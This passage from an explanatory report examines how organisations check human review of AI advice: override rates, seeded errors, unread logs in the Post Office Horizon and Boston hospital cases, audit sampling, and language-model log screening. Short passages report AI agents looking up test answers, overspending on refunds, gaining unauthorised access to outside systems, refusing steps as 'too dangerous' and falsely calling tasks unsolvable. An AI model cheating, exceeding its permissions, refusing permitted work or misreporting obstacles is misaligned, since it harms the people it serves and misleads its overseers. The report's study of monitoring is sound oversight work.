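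Changes in the override rate are more useful as a reason to investigate. If overrides fell from 3% to 0.5% in the month after the office raised its daily quota, and the advice system and the mix of claims had stayed the same, hurried review would be a plausible cause. The fall might instead reflect better advice if the supplier had corrected a common error that month.

Looking at which recommendations people reject is more revealing. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined this at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong scores. The researchers compared these with scores they recalculated afterwards and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool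 when the displayed score was wrong, even where rejecting its advice required a supervisor's approval.

The call workers did not know about the fault, but they had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. An overall override rate would not have shown how selective they were. The researchers could detect this only because they had both the scores the workers saw and the data needed to recalculate them. A wrong score does not necessarily mean a wrong decision, since a family with an inflated score might still have needed a visit.

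### Whether other reviewers agree

An office can give the same case to a second person and compare the answers, but when most recommendations are right, agreement is high almost regardless of how people review. Two caseworkers who accept every recommendation agree on 100% of claims, and two who each reject 1% at random still agree on 98%.

Suppose instead that two careful caseworkers each catch 60% of wrong recommendations, independently, and never reject a right one. They agree on 99.5% of claims, hardly more than the random pair. The office can see the difference by looking only at rejections. Over a day's 2,000 claims, the careful caseworkers would each reject 12, and about seven of those would be the same claims. The random ones would each reject 20, usually with none in common.

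Competent people differ on borderline claims, so disagreement doesn't always mean that someone was careless. Agreement can be misleading too. If the only document both caseworkers have contains the employer's wrong label, both may carefully reach the same wrong answer. A second reviewer who can see the first one's decision can also copy it.

One of the PxDx denials went to three reviewers. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it as "not medically necessary". He appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency. ProPublica notes that he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, a doctor from an outside company reviewed his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna eventually paid.

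The agreement between Cigna's two doctors therefore gave little assurance. One overturned denial doesn't show how many others were wrong, and neither would the company's appeal figures, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

A second check can also catch mistakes in only one direction. Privacy International describes a quality check on the EMRT's cases in which a checker could send back a decision to move someone off an ankle tag. For decisions to keep the tag on, the training materials mention only a report with feedback. If that is how the check worked, it could correct decisions that were too lenient but not those that were too strict, and officials who wanted to avoid returned work had a reason to keep the tag on.

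### Measuring review with seeded errors

A seeded error is a recommendation that the office knows is wrong and places among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. Unlike the other signs, seeded errors measure the catch rate directly. If the benefits office seeds 50 errors and caseworkers spot the fault in 30 and reject them for it, the measured catch rate is 60%. Caseworkers who rejected 1% of claims at random would reject an average of 0.5 of the 50 seeded errors.

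Fifty tests leave considerable uncertainty, because a different 50 might have given a different result. A common approximation for the 95% interval is

catch rate ± 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ number of seeded errors)

With a rate of 0.6 and 50 errors, the margin of error is about 0.14, so the interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. Seeding 200 errors would narrow it to 53% to 67%. The result describes the whole office, not individual caseworkers. Fifty errors spread over 20 caseworkers is two or three each, which is far too few to rank them.

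The office also needs to test whether caseworkers are too suspicious of the recommendations. A caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch all 50 seeded errors but decide nearly every real claim wrongly. The office can test for this by having someone establish the right answer for a set of ordinary claims and counting how many correct recommendations caseworkers reject.

With a measured catch rate, the office can estimate how many errors it misses. If caseworkers catch 60% of wrong recommendations and correctly reject 12 in a day, there were probably about 20 wrong recommendations (12 ÷ 0.6), and about eight were approved. At the two ends of the catch rate's interval, the total would be about 16 or 26, before allowing for chance variation in the 12.

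This estimate works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. In the emissions experiment, people caught most digit slips but fewer than a third of figures that broke a rule. An office that seeded only digit slips would measure a high catch rate but learn little about how often reviewers catch misapplied rules. A manager who wants a good result may seed easy errors, so someone outside the team should choose the errors, preferably by copying mistakes that appeals have uncovered.

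The ICO lists a related test, "mystery shopping", among its optional measures. A reviewer who disagrees with the AI is given deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. This would show whether reviewers stand by a sound objection, while seeded errors show whether they object at all. The guidance does not specify how many tests to run or how to protect real cases.

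One objection to seeding errors is that it deceives staff. The mammogram experiment also deceived its radiologists, but their involvement ended with the experiment, while caseworkers have to go on trusting their employer. An office can avoid much of the deception by announcing that it seeds errors and keeping secret only which claims contain them. Similarly, airport screeners know that software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The software identifies each test image soon after they respond to it or miss it.

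Staff who know about the tests may review more carefully. That would distort a one-off measurement, because the catch rate could fall again afterwards. If the office seeds errors all year, the extra care becomes part of normal work and the measurement reflects it accurately. The office should also keep the results out of individual appraisals, because otherwise caseworkers have a reason to warn one another about a suspicious claim or to reject anything that looks like a test.

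Seeding could also harm real claimants. If the office changed a correct recommendation on a live claim to a refusal and the caseworker missed the error, someone could lose their rent money because of a test. The diagnostic experiments avoided this by using recorded images and sounds, so nobody's treatment depended on the answers. The benefits office could use invented claims or altered copies of closed ones, with names and other identifying details changed. The software would hide from the caseworker which claims were tests, block any letters or payments for them, and keep their results out of the real statistics.

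Even harmless tests take time away from people who are waiting. At 4.2 minutes each, 50 seeded errors would take three and a half hours of caseworkers' time. Spread over ten working days, the tests would add five claims a day among 2,000. The office should also make sure that staff cannot set aside a claim they suspect is a test, since some claims that look invented will belong to real people.

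## Why stored logs go unread

Records of the time spent on a claim and the reasons typed into a form can show whether anyone reviewed the claim, but only if someone reads them. The UK's Post Office and a hospital group in Boston both had records that could have exposed faults in their software, but neither routinely read them. Neither system used AI, but an office with an AI advice system could neglect its logs for the same reasons.

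### No named reader

At Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, software checks patients' records against a set of rules and shows an alert when something seems wrong, such as a missing drug. Clinicians can override the alert and type a reason. The hospitals stored these reasons for audit but did not pass them on to the people who maintained the rules. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) recount in *Cranky comments* that a student researcher reviewing overrides noticed by chance how angry some of the comments were.

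One alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who seemed not to be taking one. One clinician typed "He is on beta blocker!" and another wrote "you are stupid". Some of these patients were already taking carvedilol, a beta blocker that the software listed under a different class of drug, so the alert appeared anyway.

The researchers then looked for faults systematically. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules had triggered at least one alert, and 120 of those rules had received ten or more comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments on each of the 120, 4,868 in all, and compared them with patients' records and the rule's logic. A second reviewer checked the conclusions.

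| Finding | Rules | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 62 | At least one alert appeared when the rule's stated logic did not call for it |
| Could be improved | 13 | The rule worked as written but overlooked something important in a patient's record |
| Not broken | 45 | The reviewers found neither problem |

The 75 faulty rules made up 63% of those checked and 27% of all the rules in use. A single wrong alert was enough for a rule to count as faulty, so these figures don't show how often the rules gave wrong alerts. But nobody checked the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and some of those were probably faulty too.

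One frequent fault was in a rule about low potassium, which misfired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed", which describes a spoiled blood sample, instead of a number. After the hospitals corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. A supervisor who watched only the number of alerts might never have suspected this rule, because a rule that has been wrong since it was installed can produce a steady number of alerts.

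Partners now sends the team that maintains the rules a daily email of the comments, which highlights those with wording or punctuation that seems irritable. The comments are the same as before, but they are now read by people who can correct the fault.

Researchers elsewhere have studied such comments on a smaller scale. *Why do users override alerts?* used a language model to summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt University's medical centre. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 98 comments on a single blood-pressure alert, including some from users who disagreed with its recommendation. Neither repeated the Boston check across a hospital's whole set of rules, so they don't show whether a quarter of the rules in other hospitals are faulty. Faults do occur elsewhere, though. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning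 Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared, by accident, when outpatient staff opened a patient's record.

### Too many alerts

Reading comments helps only if people write useful ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where users overrode more than four million medication alerts. They selected no reason for 38% of these overrides and typed a comment on fewer than 0.5%. About two-thirds of the typed comments were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

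People who receive many irrelevant alerts tend to stop paying attention to the relevant ones too, which researchers call alert fatigue. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts about 20 medicines and judged only 28 (7%) clinically relevant. They had chosen medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher.

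These studies concern clinicians treating patients, so it is only a reasonable guess that auditors react similarly to automatic warnings about a log. If 7% of the warnings in the hypothetical benefits office mattered, an auditor would have to investigate about 14 to find one that did. The office's two auditors, who can together reconstruct 33 cases a day, would find two or three a day. After a few weeks, they might well start closing warnings unread.

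### No time set aside

The evidence that people leave logs unread for lack of time is mainly arithmetic. Reconstructing every recommendation in the benefits office would take 119 caseworkers, and no office will hire that many to check the work of 20. If a manager tells the auditors to "review the logs", they cannot do it and will probably put work with a deadline first.

Some logs, however, take little time to read. The 120 rules in Boston received 36,369 comments in about 22 months, or 55 a day, averaging 25 characters each. If each comment took 20 seconds to read, a day's comments would take about 18 minutes. Aaron and colleagues concluded that a daily manual review was feasible. Lack of time is therefore a poor explanation for what happened to these comments before the student noticed them. A manager can find out whether time is the obstacle by comparing the hours a log would take to read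 with the hours someone has to read it.

### Logs held by a supplier

Horizon is the accounting system in the UK's Post Office branches, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. The subpostmasters who ran branches had to pay for shortfalls that appeared in their accounts. Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters and other branch workers in England and Wales based on Horizon's figures (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). It treated those figures as proof of losses that only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain.

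Horizon's figures were not reliable enough for that. The High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) found that Horizon had contained numerous bugs (published in the evidence of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2026). In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal heard the appeals of 42 former subpostmasters convicted of dishonesty. It quashed 39 of those convictions, as it confirmed in a later judgment (Court of Appeal, 2021).

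A fuller record existed all along. Fujitsu's contract had required one since 1999, according to the *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, which the company's director gave to the Inquiry (Patterson, 2023). The contract called for an audit trail that covered all transactions and events, could not be altered or deleted, and met the Post Office's requirements for supporting prosecutions. This "audit data" included the keys people pressed in the branch. The High Court judge called it the best evidence available of what had happened on Horizon.

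Fujitsu held the audit data, and the Post Office had to request it. Under the procedure in force in 2005, a Fujitsu analyst searched the archive, copied selected fields into a spreadsheet and posted it on a CD to the Post Office's casework manager. Fujitsu did not see how much of this the Post Office passed on to a subpostmaster. The contract covered a certain number of requests a year, and Fujitsu charged for each additional one. The figures discussed in court were in the hundreds of pounds.

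The technical experts for both sides agreed that the Post Office did not consult the full audit data before deciding how to handle discrepancies or issuing "transaction corrections", which changed a branch's accounts and could leave the subpostmaster owing money. It relied instead on management data, much of it from a system called Credence.

It is harder to establish how often the Post Office consulted audit data before a prosecution. It did so in some cases, and Fujitsu supplied extracts in 2010 for the trial of Seema Misra. Fujitsu has identified about 2,400 requests from November 2002 onwards, but the total can't be converted into a share of prosecutions because at least two requests concerned a branch whose subpostmaster the Post Office pursued in a civil case. The judge nevertheless saw no justification for the Post Office's "reluctance" to consult the data in serious disputes, and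 said this applied without doubt to any dispute involving criminal proceedings.

In October 2012 a customer at the Post Office's Lepton branch paid a telephone bill of £76.09, and Horizon then recorded a reversal of the payment. The Post Office told the subpostmaster to make up the difference. He paid, but he denied reversing the transaction and brought in a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. The management data, held in Credence, indicated that he had reversed it, but a Fujitsu engineer who consulted the audit data found that he had not. The judge pointed out that if the subpostmaster had simply paid and let the matter drop, the Post Office would have kept money it wasn't entitled to and the error in the management data would not have emerged.

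The Post Office's barrister argued that it was unrealistic to "crack open" a sealed store of audit data hundreds of times a day, and the claimants' own expert accepted that consulting it for every correction would be very slow and expensive. The judge agreed about routine corrections but not about disputes, where he wrote that "there is little point in having audit data if it is not consulted." The seal protected the data from being changed, and people could read the data without changing it.

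Some internal Post Office documents suggested that Fujitsu's charges may have discouraged requests. Cost is therefore a plausible but unproven cause, and the judge did not accept it as an excuse. Faults in the management data should also have made the Post Office more willing to pay. In 2011, the accountants Ernst & Young warned that several users could alter Credence reports without a documented request, test or approval. An office that rents an AI advice system could face a similar problem if its supplier holds the logs. A contractual right to see them is of limited use if each request costs hundreds of pounds and the people handling disputes have no budget for it.

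### Formats made for machines

Even when the audit data reached the Post Office, it was hard to interpret. The standard fields included a user's ID, the counter position, a product number and a sales value. The Inquiry asked Fujitsu whether this data would have let a subpostmaster tell if Horizon was working correctly in their branch. Patterson replied that Fujitsu could not confirm that the data was sufficient on its own.

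The extracts also had oddities that only a specialist would recognise. Later pages of the same statement, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), describe a new extraction tool that in 2010 began listing some transactions twice. The duplicates were in the audit records but not in the branch accounts, and a subpostmaster would have had no way of knowing that. Fujitsu's fault records also mention extracts that failed to identify reversals, the kind of event at issue in Lepton.

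The judge acknowledged that some subpostmasters would not immediately understand the data, but did not consider this a reason to leave it unread. A reader would have needed help from someone who knew the system, and for Horizon that meant Fujitsu, whose software was under suspicion. This does not prove that the format stopped the Post Office from asking for more data.

The log of an AI advice system can be just as opaque. In the £900 claim, a line such as "cat=REG conf=0.93 src=PR-0301" might contain the model's entire conclusion about the back pay. An appeal officer would learn more from "The system treated the £900 as regular income." The software could produce that sentence from the same data, but someone has to ask for it when the office buys the system, because a developer who uses the log only to fix faults doesn't need it.

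### Deletion before harm surfaces

Fujitsu originally kept Horizon's audit data for 18 months. It extended this to seven years in January 2004 and suspended deletion in June 2014, so its archive now goes back to about June 2007. In 2021, the Court of Appeal decided appeals from prosecutions that had begun as early as 2003.

The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran the Marine Drive branch in Bridlington. In 2023 the Inquiry asked Fujitsu for the original log files behind a spreadsheet of his branch's transactions on 2 February 2004. Fujitsu no longer had them. Its staff found one CD with a copy of data from the branch, but it covered only 12 March to 2 April 2004, so nobody can now check the spreadsheet against the original record.

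Organisations may need to keep logs for seven years, longer than many would choose, because people who suffer from a software fault can take years to discover that others have had the same experience. Until then, each may believe that the mistake was their own. If the benefits office deletes its logs when the time limit for an ordinary appeal expires, it will lose the evidence for faults that come to light only through a pattern of cases. Any legal minimum for keeping logs has the same weakness if the harm takes longer to emerge. The office could reduce the privacy risk of keeping logs longer by removing names and retaining only the fields needed to find such patterns.

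### The risk of knowing

Someone who finds a fault in a log may have to tell the people affected, compensate them and explain why nobody noticed sooner. If they never open the log, they can truthfully say they didn't know. An organisation's lawyers might therefore see regular reading as a source of liability, especially if it produces a written list of faults that the organisation can't afford to fix.

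This explanation rests on argument. People seldom write down that they would prefer not to know, so evidence would be scarce even if the motive were common. The Horizon litigation offers some possible examples. Internal documents showed Fujitsu staff debating whether to tell the Post Office or subpostmasters about problems. The Post Office also kept no figures on how many challenges to its transaction corrections succeeded, which it would have needed to judge how well it handled discrepancies. In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, a judge describes the case of Mrs Stubbs, who said the Post Office had promised her MP "a full investigation". On the evidence at that trial, the investigation had consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". A wish not to know could explain all of this, but so could disorganisation or sincere confidence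 in the software.

Not reading a log is also a poor legal defence if a court can ask why the organisation kept it. The Post Office had a contract for a detailed audit trail, which made its failure to use the data harder to excuse. However, a manager who avoids an awkward discovery by not reading a log may no longer work for the organisation by the time a court asks about it.

### The case for logs that nobody reads

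An unread log can still be useful. A caseworker tempted to approve a friend's claim may decide against it because they know the log will contain their name, even if nobody has opened the log for months. An unread log also intrudes less on staff and claimants than one that a supervisor studies every morning. If something goes wrong, the evidence is there. In the Lepton case, a record that the Post Office did not normally consult cleared the subpostmaster once somebody looked at it.

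Some respondents to the survey by Chappidi and colleagues said that record-keeping had made employees more careful, which gives the argument about deterrence some support. But deterrence works only on people who know they are doing something wrong, and nobody in Boston meant to leave carvedilol out of a rule. Deterrence also requires staff to believe that somebody might read the log, and they will stop believing it if they notice that nobody does.

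Keeping logs for investigations works only if someone learns that there is something to investigate and the log still exists when they do.

| Event | How anyone would learn of it without routine reading | Would the log still exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner crash | It is obvious at once | Usually, because the recorders are built to survive |
| False shortfall in Horizon | The subpostmaster sees a shortfall, but not its cause | For 18 months at first, later for seven years |
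| Faulty hospital alert | A clinician notices but may tell nobody | Yes, in the Boston case |
| Wrong refusal of a benefit | The claimant has to suspect a mistake and appeal | Only if the appeal comes before deletion |

Airliners are the best example of why unread records can be worth keeping. Nobody listens to the cockpit recording from an ordinary flight, but investigators search for the flight recorders after a crash and have the authority to read them. This works less reliably for smaller incidents, because many cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours of sound. If the crew reports a problem the next day, later flights may already have recorded over the relevant audio.

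Wrong refusals are much easier to overlook than crashes. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 100 people, five appeal, and the office has already deleted the logs for two of them. The logs then directly help three people. An investigator might use one of those three cases to find the fault behind the other 97 refusals, but would have to search for similar claims by reading the logs of decisions that nobody appealed.

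AI systems can also cause harm that the victims don't notice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 stored test runs in July 2026, after a disclosure by its rival OpenAI, and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had detected nothing.

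Also, if nobody reads a log, nobody finds out when it stops working. In May 2001, Fujitsu tried to retrieve Horizon data for the Post Office's internal crime manager and could not read the tape covering 8 to 14 August 2000. The problem had gone undetected for about nine months. Fujitsu sent the tape to its offices for examination, but the courier lost it. The duplicate tape, from another data centre, was also damaged, and specialists estimated that only 85% of its data was recoverable. Fujitsu eventually used other archives to reduce the gap from six days to one. It then introduced a check that reads data back as soon as it is written to tape.

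Airlines use flight data monitoring to learn from ordinary flights as well as accidents. Software picks out events such as hard landings or unusually steep approaches, and analysts look for patterns among them. If crews keep approaching the same runway too fast, the airline can change its training or ask for a different approach procedure before a plane runs off the end. Accident recorders would not have revealed this pattern, because a single fast approach that ends safely would probably never lead to an investigation.

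A benefits office could review its logs after a complaint or an overturned refusal, as airlines review flight data after an accident. It could also use the same basic data to look for unusual payments or sudden changes in the refusal rate, as airlines monitor flights for steep approaches. Airlines commonly agree with pilots to limit the use of monitoring data for discipline, because crews who fear punishment have reason to resist monitoring. Caseworkers would have the same reason, particularly if the first result of reading the logs were a list of the slowest staff.

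## Choosing which records to read and acting on them

The hypothetical benefits office would need 119 people to reconstruct all 2,000 of a day's recommendations, but its two auditors can reconstruct only 33. Somebody has to choose which 33, and that choice affects which kinds of error the office can discover.

### What 33 cases a day can reveal

The simplest method is to pick cases at random. The chance that the auditors find at least one error is then

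1 − (1 − p × d)^n

where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the auditors' catch rate and n is the number of cases they read. A case produces a finding only if the recommendation is wrong and the auditor notices, which has a probability of p × d. The bracket is therefore the chance that one case produces nothing, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n cases produce nothing. In the office, p is 1% and d is 60%.

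| Cases read at random | Working days for two auditors | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 18% |
| 165 | 5 | 63% |
| 660 | 20 | 98% |

If auditors read records at random for a month, the office will almost certainly learn that its system makes mistakes. This will do little for the people affected, because the auditors will find only about four of the about 400 wrong recommendations the system makes in those 20 days.

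The same formula shows how much an office can conclude from finding no errors. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) calculates that if people inspect 1,000 ballots and find no errors, they can be 99% confident that the error rate is below 0.46%. That assumes they notice every error. The benefits auditors miss 40% of errors, so they need to read more cases to reach the same conclusion. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of recommendations are wrong, they would have to read about 500 cases without finding an error, which takes 15 working days.

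*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) allows for missed errors in a similar way. It estimates how many transcripts, or full logs of an AI agent's work on a test task, a reviewer must read to rule out a fault rate of 5% or more. People who catch 80% of faults would need to find no faults in about 75 transcripts, while software that catches half would need to find none in about 120.

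The formula assumes that the auditors could pick the same case twice. *Sample Design for Audit Populations* (2018), which concerns audits of medical claims, points out that a real audit draws from a fixed set of cases in which the errors already exist. The difference is negligible when auditors read 33 cases out of 2,000, but it matters when they read a large part of a small batch. If two claims in a batch of 40 are wrong and a reader who never misses an error checks 20, the formula gives a 64% chance of finding an error, but the true figure is 76%.

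The auditors also have to choose cases at random. If they take the first 33 on the list each morning, they may see mostly claims submitted online overnight and learn little about paper claims.

### Reading where errors are likely

Auditors usually know something about where errors occur. After the £900 claim, they might flag every claim with an unusual payment or an average income close to the limit. Suppose the flagged claims make up a tenth of the total and contain 60% of the errors. Then 12 of the 200 claims flagged each day are wrong, or 6%, compared with 1% of all claims.

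| How the auditors use their 33 cases | Chance of finding an error each day | Errors found in 20 days | Unflagged cases read in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 18% | 4 | 594 |
| All from the flagged claims | 70% | 24 | 0 |
| 28 flagged, 5 unflagged | 65% | 20 | 100 |

Reading only flagged claims finds six times as many errors as reading at random. But the other eight errors a day are among the 1,800 unflagged claims, which these auditors never read. Over 220 working days, they miss 1,760 wrong recommendations.

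An office that reads only flagged claims also cannot tell whether they contain 60% of the errors or 20%. At 20%, the auditors would still find plenty of mistakes every week and feel that the method was working. Even a good flag can become outdated, because it reflects faults that somebody has already noticed, and a new version of the model might make mistakes on claims that look ordinary.

This is why the auditors should keep a random sample alongside the targeted one. Reading five unflagged claims a day lowers their daily chance of finding an error from 70% to 65%. But if a new version of the model got 5% of unflagged claims wrong, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those errors in the random sample within 20 days. The random sample is much less useful for measuring a low, steady error rate. With eight errors in 1,800 unflagged claims, the auditors would find one about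 every 75 working days.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs both kinds of audit. It examines roughly 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and it also audits suspicious returns to collect unpaid tax. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year to audit.

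In the simulation, auditing the tax returns that a model predicted would yield the most recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million for random audits. But the targeted audits gave an estimate of average under-reporting among all taxpayers that was off by 16.4%, compared with 1.5% for random audits. Choosing a tenth of the audited returns at random cut the error to 6.1%, and the loss of revenue was too small to distinguish from chance.

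Random tax audits are unpopular because they burden honest people. In the simulation, 53% of them led to no meaningful change in the tax owed, compared with 37% of targeted audits. This objection is weaker for the benefits office because claimants do not have to do anything when an auditor reads an old record, although it does intrude on their privacy.

Henderson and colleagues also tested a method that gives every return some chance of selection and suspicious returns a higher one, then weights the results to correct for the unequal chances. In the benefits office, the auditors read 28 of 200 flagged claims, so each error they find there represents about seven. They read five of 1,800 unflagged claims, so an error there represents 360. Suppose that in 20 days they find 20 errors among flagged claims and none among the others. After allowing for the errors they miss, they would estimate a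 total of about 240. A single error among the unflagged claims would raise the estimate to about 840. The true number is 400. The method is right on average, but individual estimates vary widely, as they did in the tax simulation. An office that uses it should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions.

### Events that should prompt extra reading

Complaints, successful appeals and sudden changes in the data can all justify reading particular records without waiting for a sample to include them.

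A complaint is worth reading because the claimant often knows something that the office doesn't, such as the fact that £900 was back pay. A reversal on appeal is stronger evidence, since somebody has already established that the decision was wrong, but the reason for the reversal also matters. If the claimant produced a payslip that the office had never seen, the system may have given reasonable advice on the information it had. If the payslip was in the file all along, the same fault has probably affected other people. Appeal officers could record which of these happened, and one reversal where the evidence was already on file should be enough to start a search.

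Complaints reveal wrong refusals but rarely wrong payments, because someone who receives money by mistake is unlikely to object. An office that relied on complaints would gradually correct its wrong refusals and leave its wrong payments alone, so the random sample has to cover approvals as well.

Changes in the data can warn the office before anyone complains. Suppose it normally refuses 600 of its 2,000 claims a day. Even if nothing changes, the number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

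√(2,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 20

The office can therefore expect to refuse between 560 and 640 claims on about 95% of days. A count of 700 would be a good reason to read some of that day's refusals. The cause might be harmless, such as a seasonal change in who applies, or a large employer might have changed the labels in its payroll reports.

The office should be careful about how many figures it watches. If it tracked refusals separately for 20 regions and investigated every result outside the 95% range, chance alone would produce about one false alarm a day. For refusals across the whole office, a wider limit of three standard deviations, roughly 540 to 660, would produce a false alarm less than once a year, but it would also miss smaller changes. No limit of this kind can detect a fault that has been there from the start. When a change is known in advance, such as a new income limit or model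 version, the auditors can plan to read more cases in the following weeks.

### Screening logs with a language model

A language model can read all 2,000 records and pass the suspicious ones to the auditors. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from tests of AI agents, where researchers want to know whether a score reflects what the agent did.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine sets of tasks, then used a language model to search the logs from four of those sets. The search found faults that were not visible in the scores. Some agents had looked up the test's answers online. In simulated airline bookings, agents charged the wrong credit card, and one refunded $200 when the instructions allowed $100. A test gives a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card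 details, so nobody could distinguish these failures by looking only at the scores. The search also found that one agent's built-in examples included real test questions, which made its results meaningless. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on that agent.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, used logs to check 50 of these airline tasks and found that 25 were faulty. Nine had an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When the researchers excluded the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. The rise was large partly because they looked for faults among tasks that agents had failed. Still, anyone relying on the original scores would have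 blamed the agents for mistakes in the test.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to set up such a search. In its example, agents did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks. The researchers read some logs and saw that agents had refused certain steps as "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed refusals that used other words, so the researchers defined four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal, and asked a language model to sort the logs. When they compared its answers with human labels, they noticed that some agents had given up by claiming that the task was unsolvable. They added this to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the search again.

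The benefits office could follow the same steps, first reading some records and then writing down exactly what it is looking for. If the fault is visible in the numbers, ordinary software can find it more cheaply and reliably than a language model. For example, a short program can find every refusal that depends on one unusual payment. A language model is more useful for text, where a suitable criterion might be: "The claimant's letter describes a payment as a one-off, and the caseworker's reason does not mention this." The office should ask the model to quote the relevant sentence, since Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes report things that are not there. A category for unclear cases helps expose gaps in the criterion.

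People then check samples of both the records the model flagged and those it didn't. Ideally they judge each record before seeing the model's answer, so that it can't influence them. Suppose a language model had picked out the flagged tenth of claims in the earlier example.

| Screening result | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 1,792 | 1,800 |

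The auditors would soon learn from reading flagged claims that only 6% of them are wrong, though that is six times the rate among all claims. Learning what the model misses is harder. Even an auditor who checked 50 unflagged claims and judged every one correctly would have only a 20% chance of seeing any of the eight errors the model missed, and might conclude that it misses nothing.

Researchers have the same difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues checked only flagged logs, because confirming or rejecting a flag is much easier than establishing that a long log has no fault. People agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags they checked, depending on the task, but this doesn't show how many faults the model missed. Mohl and colleagues checked both flagged and unflagged transcripts. They estimate that a reasonably good measure of the share of faults a screening model catches requires about 100 confirmed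 faults, which means reading around 1,000 transcripts if one in ten has a fault. At the office's rate of one in 100, the auditors would have to read 10,000 claims, which would take about 300 days of their time. They could read fewer by planting errors and counting how many the model catches, provided that the planted errors resemble real ones.

Mohl and colleagues found catch rates from 17% to 93%, depending on the model and the type of fault. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may do better. Their human reviewers could see the screening results, which may have made the models look more accurate than they were. Many false alarms occurred because the models lacked information about what the task's designers had intended. In one set of tasks, agents were supposed to install missing software, but the screening models reported its absence as a fault. A benefits office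 would also need to explain its rules carefully to the model. Otherwise the model might flag every seasonal worker for irregular pay.

These catch rates can't be applied to advice systems. The agents' logs can run to thousands of steps, while a benefits record is short and has a fixed structure, which should make it easier to read. But a benefits claim has no answer key, and its text contains personal information that the office may not be allowed to send to an outside supplier. The procedure applies better, particularly the rule that people must also read unflagged records. Dubois and colleagues also say the screening setup needs rechecking whenever the screening model changes.

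One objection to machine screening is that the screener needs checking, and so does whatever checks it, without end. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, so a model that is a poor agent may still screen logs competently. That seems plausible, though the range of catch rates suggests that finding the behaviour can still be hard. In the benefits office, the chain of checks can end with people reading the five unflagged claims each day.

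### Errors that the screener shares with the system

Screening is much less useful if the screening model makes the same mistakes as the system it screens. An advice system that treats the word "salary" as proof of regular income will wrongly refuse the £900 claim. A screening model that interprets the label the same way will not flag the refusal. The eight errors it misses each day might then all come from this one fault and affect the same kind of claimant, such as people who receive back pay.

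*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they come from the same developer or share a basic design. The overlap was also greater among more accurate models, so replacing the screening model with a better one may not make its errors more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two specialised grading models from different suppliers and found that their errors were correlated too, so using a different kind of software doesn't guarantee independent errors either.

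A second screening model therefore helps less than it would if the two models missed errors independently. Two models that each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, but only 60% if they missed the same errors. Mohl and colleagues used two models to look for tasks whose answers had leaked to the agent. One caught 70% and the other 42%. Together they caught 75%, compared with the roughly 83% expected from independent models. For tasks with unclear answer formats, the combined figure was 61%, about what independence would predict. The samples were small, so the difference between the two results could be chance.

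Agreement between models can also create false confidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes ten language models voting eight to two for an answer, where three of the eight share a blind spot. The eight votes therefore provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. In the airline study, two screening models both flagged at least six tasks that the researchers judged sound, so trusting every flag the models agreed on would have produced false alarms.

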